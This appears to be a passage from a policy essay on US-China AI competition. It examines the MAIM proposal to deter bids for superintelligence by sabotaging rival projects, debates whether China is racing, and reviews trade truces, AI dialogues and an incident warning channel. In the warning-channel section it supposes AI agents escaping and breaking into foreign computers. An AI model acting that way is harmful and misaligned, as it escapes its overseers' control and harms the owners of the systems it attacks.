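A state cannot punish a rival by racing if the rival is about to win outright. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a faster punishment. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, others would sabotage the project. They would start with covert interference, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

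MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only to a limited extent. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to strike back, but Tan argues that a state whose rival already has AGI could not credibly threaten to do so. Sabotage therefore has to happen before the rival has AGI. Sabotage also ruins cooperation in Root's model, but under MAIM it depends on what the rival does. This condition matters because a state that expects sabotage however it behaves has no reason to hold back.

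Suppose that a state gains V if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses C if it fails. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if the chance of stopping the bid is greater than V/(V + C). If the gain is ten times the loss, sabotage must work more than about 91% of the time. If sabotage works only half the time, the loss must be larger than the gain.

**Can states see the bid in time?** Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design their successors without human researchers. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave rivals time to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that the recursion might happen too fast for that. Companies also approach the line in small steps,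 none of which would clearly justify an attack. Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI, as Mowshowitz describes it, would take an American company towards this line in the ordinary course of business.

AI Frontiers describes both missed advances and false alarms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, while a stockpile of chips intended for a national cloud service could look like a bid for superintelligence. False alarms would probably outnumber real ones. If there were a 2% chance of a real bid in any year, and spies noticed 80% of real bids but raised a false alarm in 10% of the years without one, only about one alarm in seven would be real.

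Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States could respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a training run may look the same whether or not it is part of a bid for dominance.

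A threat to punish a rival with sabotage is more believable than a threat to punish it by racing, because the punisher gains by carrying out the sabotage. But the punisher would gain just as much by sabotaging a rival that had kept to the rules, so obeying them offers little protection.

Experts disagree about how well sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply of the best chips is fragile. The RAND strategist Michael Mazarr replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, which the other could not hit without nuclear weapons. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the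 machines it could have affected. In the few war games that MIRI's essay draws on, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects, and both keep going.

Another group of RAND researchers, including Mazarr, asked why a state would stop its project voluntarily if the worst it faced was losing the project, since stopping would have almost the same result. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. That would help, but it falls short of deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubt that sabotage would be as reliable a threat as nuclear retaliation, partly because the victim might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja think this matters little, because a state that expects to lose its project has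 reason to hold back no matter who the saboteur is.

**Is the threat proportionate?** The RAND researchers call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that stopping one is self-defence. They propose starting with minor interference and escalating in steps, so that the other side has chances to back down. But MIRI points out that if minor interference only delays a project, the threat must grow until it covers things unrelated to AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence to racing, but warn that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if better security made covert sabotage impossible, leaving only missile strikes. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, though they note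 that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

States would therefore doubt the large threats that might deter them. They would believe the small ones, but these may not be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja fairly reply that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack each other even without a doctrine for doing so. Clear lines and inspections could make such attacks less likely. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres. These are easier to monitor, but the earlier line would also delay some of AI's benefits.

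Mazarr recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends preparing to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes. In Jervis's terms, sabotage makes racing alone less attractive, while resilience reduces the harm to a country that holds back when its rival doesn't. A country can also build resilience without knowing exactly what its rival is doing. But resilience would not help much if superintelligence gave its owner complete military dominance. Mazarr thinks such dominance is unlikely because AI will probably advance gradually and unevenly.

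### Is China racing at all?

These arguments treat China as a competitor trying to reach AGI first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, rejects this in a 2026 book chapter titled "The most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote the chapter's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They write that some of the people telling this story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if US policymakers think regulation would help China.

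American officials talk about a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House called its 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race". China's "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, instead aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and sets no date for AGI. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race.

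A 2017 Chinese national plan set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, and AI Frontiers assumes that China wants to win. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

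Much of this evidence fits more than one explanation. A country would copy its rival's models whether it was racing for AGI or content to follow at lower cost. A secret project would not appear in public plans. Since 2022, American export controls have limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so China may seem not to want to race when in fact it cannot. The evidence shows that China is competing hard in AI, but not that its government is compromising safety to reach AGI sooner.

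Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument matters even if it is only partly right, because describing AI development as a race can help start one. Suppose China has the stag hunt payoffs used above, so it does better to hold back only if the chance of American restraint is above one in three. At first it puts that chance at one half. Then American leaders announce that they must win at all costs, and China lowers its estimate to one fifth. It now does better to race, although its goals have not changed. American officials see China speed up and conclude that they were right. Katzke and Futerman argue that both countries are in this kind of trust dilemma, which would make such announcements especially harmful.

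The American government could also make the opposite mistake of dismissing the race as a fiction, and if China is racing, the United States would then hold back alone. Watching what China builds is therefore more useful than assuming either that it is racing or that it isn't.

### What have the two governments exchanged?

The clearest tit-for-tat between them concerns trade. In late September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist. Ten days later Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. At the end of October each agreed to suspend its new measure for a year. Each side could see within days what the other had done, and each could restore its own measure if the other broke the deal. China still kept some leverage. Financial News (2026) noted that the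 Beijing summit in May 2026 produced no specific agreement on rare earths, only an American statement that China would address concerns about shortages. In September 2026 negotiators discussed extending the suspensions, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Washington has also repeatedly loosened its controls on AI chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government is not consistently racing. But selling chips is not restraint either, because it speeds China up without slowing the United States down. Nvidia's sales and the wider trade negotiations better explain the looser controls. Tighter controls would not necessarily slow China for long. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions would only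 push the country's companies to become self-sufficient.

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to start a new round when they met at the Beijing summit two years later. Both also endorsed "strategic stability" there, but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their official accounts and finds that they meant different things by it. The first new AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations. This gives both sides something to bargain with, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the talks on safety.

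At the Washington summit later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The Chinese text calls the dialogue an AI dialogue, while the American one calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term AI. In November, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

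A warning channel could prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But rivals would want such a channel even if both kept racing, so it is little evidence that either would slow down. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. The two sides also have other reasons to talk. Former American officials told Chow that the meetings give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media said Washington had asked for the meetings because it feared losing its lead.

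After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But most governments would want their own commanders in charge anyway, and neither side can easily check how the other's forces make decisions.

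When American AI executives called for slower development in September, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and Beijing compared the calls to a "Cold War playbook", as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) reported. This reaction does not show whether China would accept joint restraint on equal terms, because Amodei had proposed slowing down while American export controls stayed in place, which would mean China staying behind. His essay had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

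Trump also refused, because slowing down would let China catch up. He said that the United States was ahead and that "I want to keep it that way". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that this concern made him reluctant to add new safeguards, even when he agreed to the warning channel. A leader who values being ahead this much may prefer racing alone to joint restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. Such statements give Beijing less reason to expect American restraint.

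Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, though six countries and ten companies did. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Because they committed to so little, not signing is only weak evidence that either government wants to race. The two governments had already agreed to warn each other about incidents, so they may prefer to deal with each other directly.

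Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", and in September the White House was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). The delay might be a concession in return for something, but neither government has said what. Around the time of the May summit, Washington sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered its companies to ignore the sanctions, Axios reports. When two countries do this much to each other at once, an observer can later pair almost any two acts and call them reciprocity. The suspensions of October 2025 are more convincing evidence of reciprocity because the governments announced them as a single bargain.

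A similar bargain over AI is conceivable. The United States could sell China chips in monthly batches for a declared data centre, as long as inspectors could check how the chips were used there. If the inspectors lost access, the United States would withhold the next batch. Each side would see a breach within weeks and could respond without sabotage or a wider trade war. But the chips already delivered would remain in China, so the first batches would have to be small enough for Washington to risk losing them.
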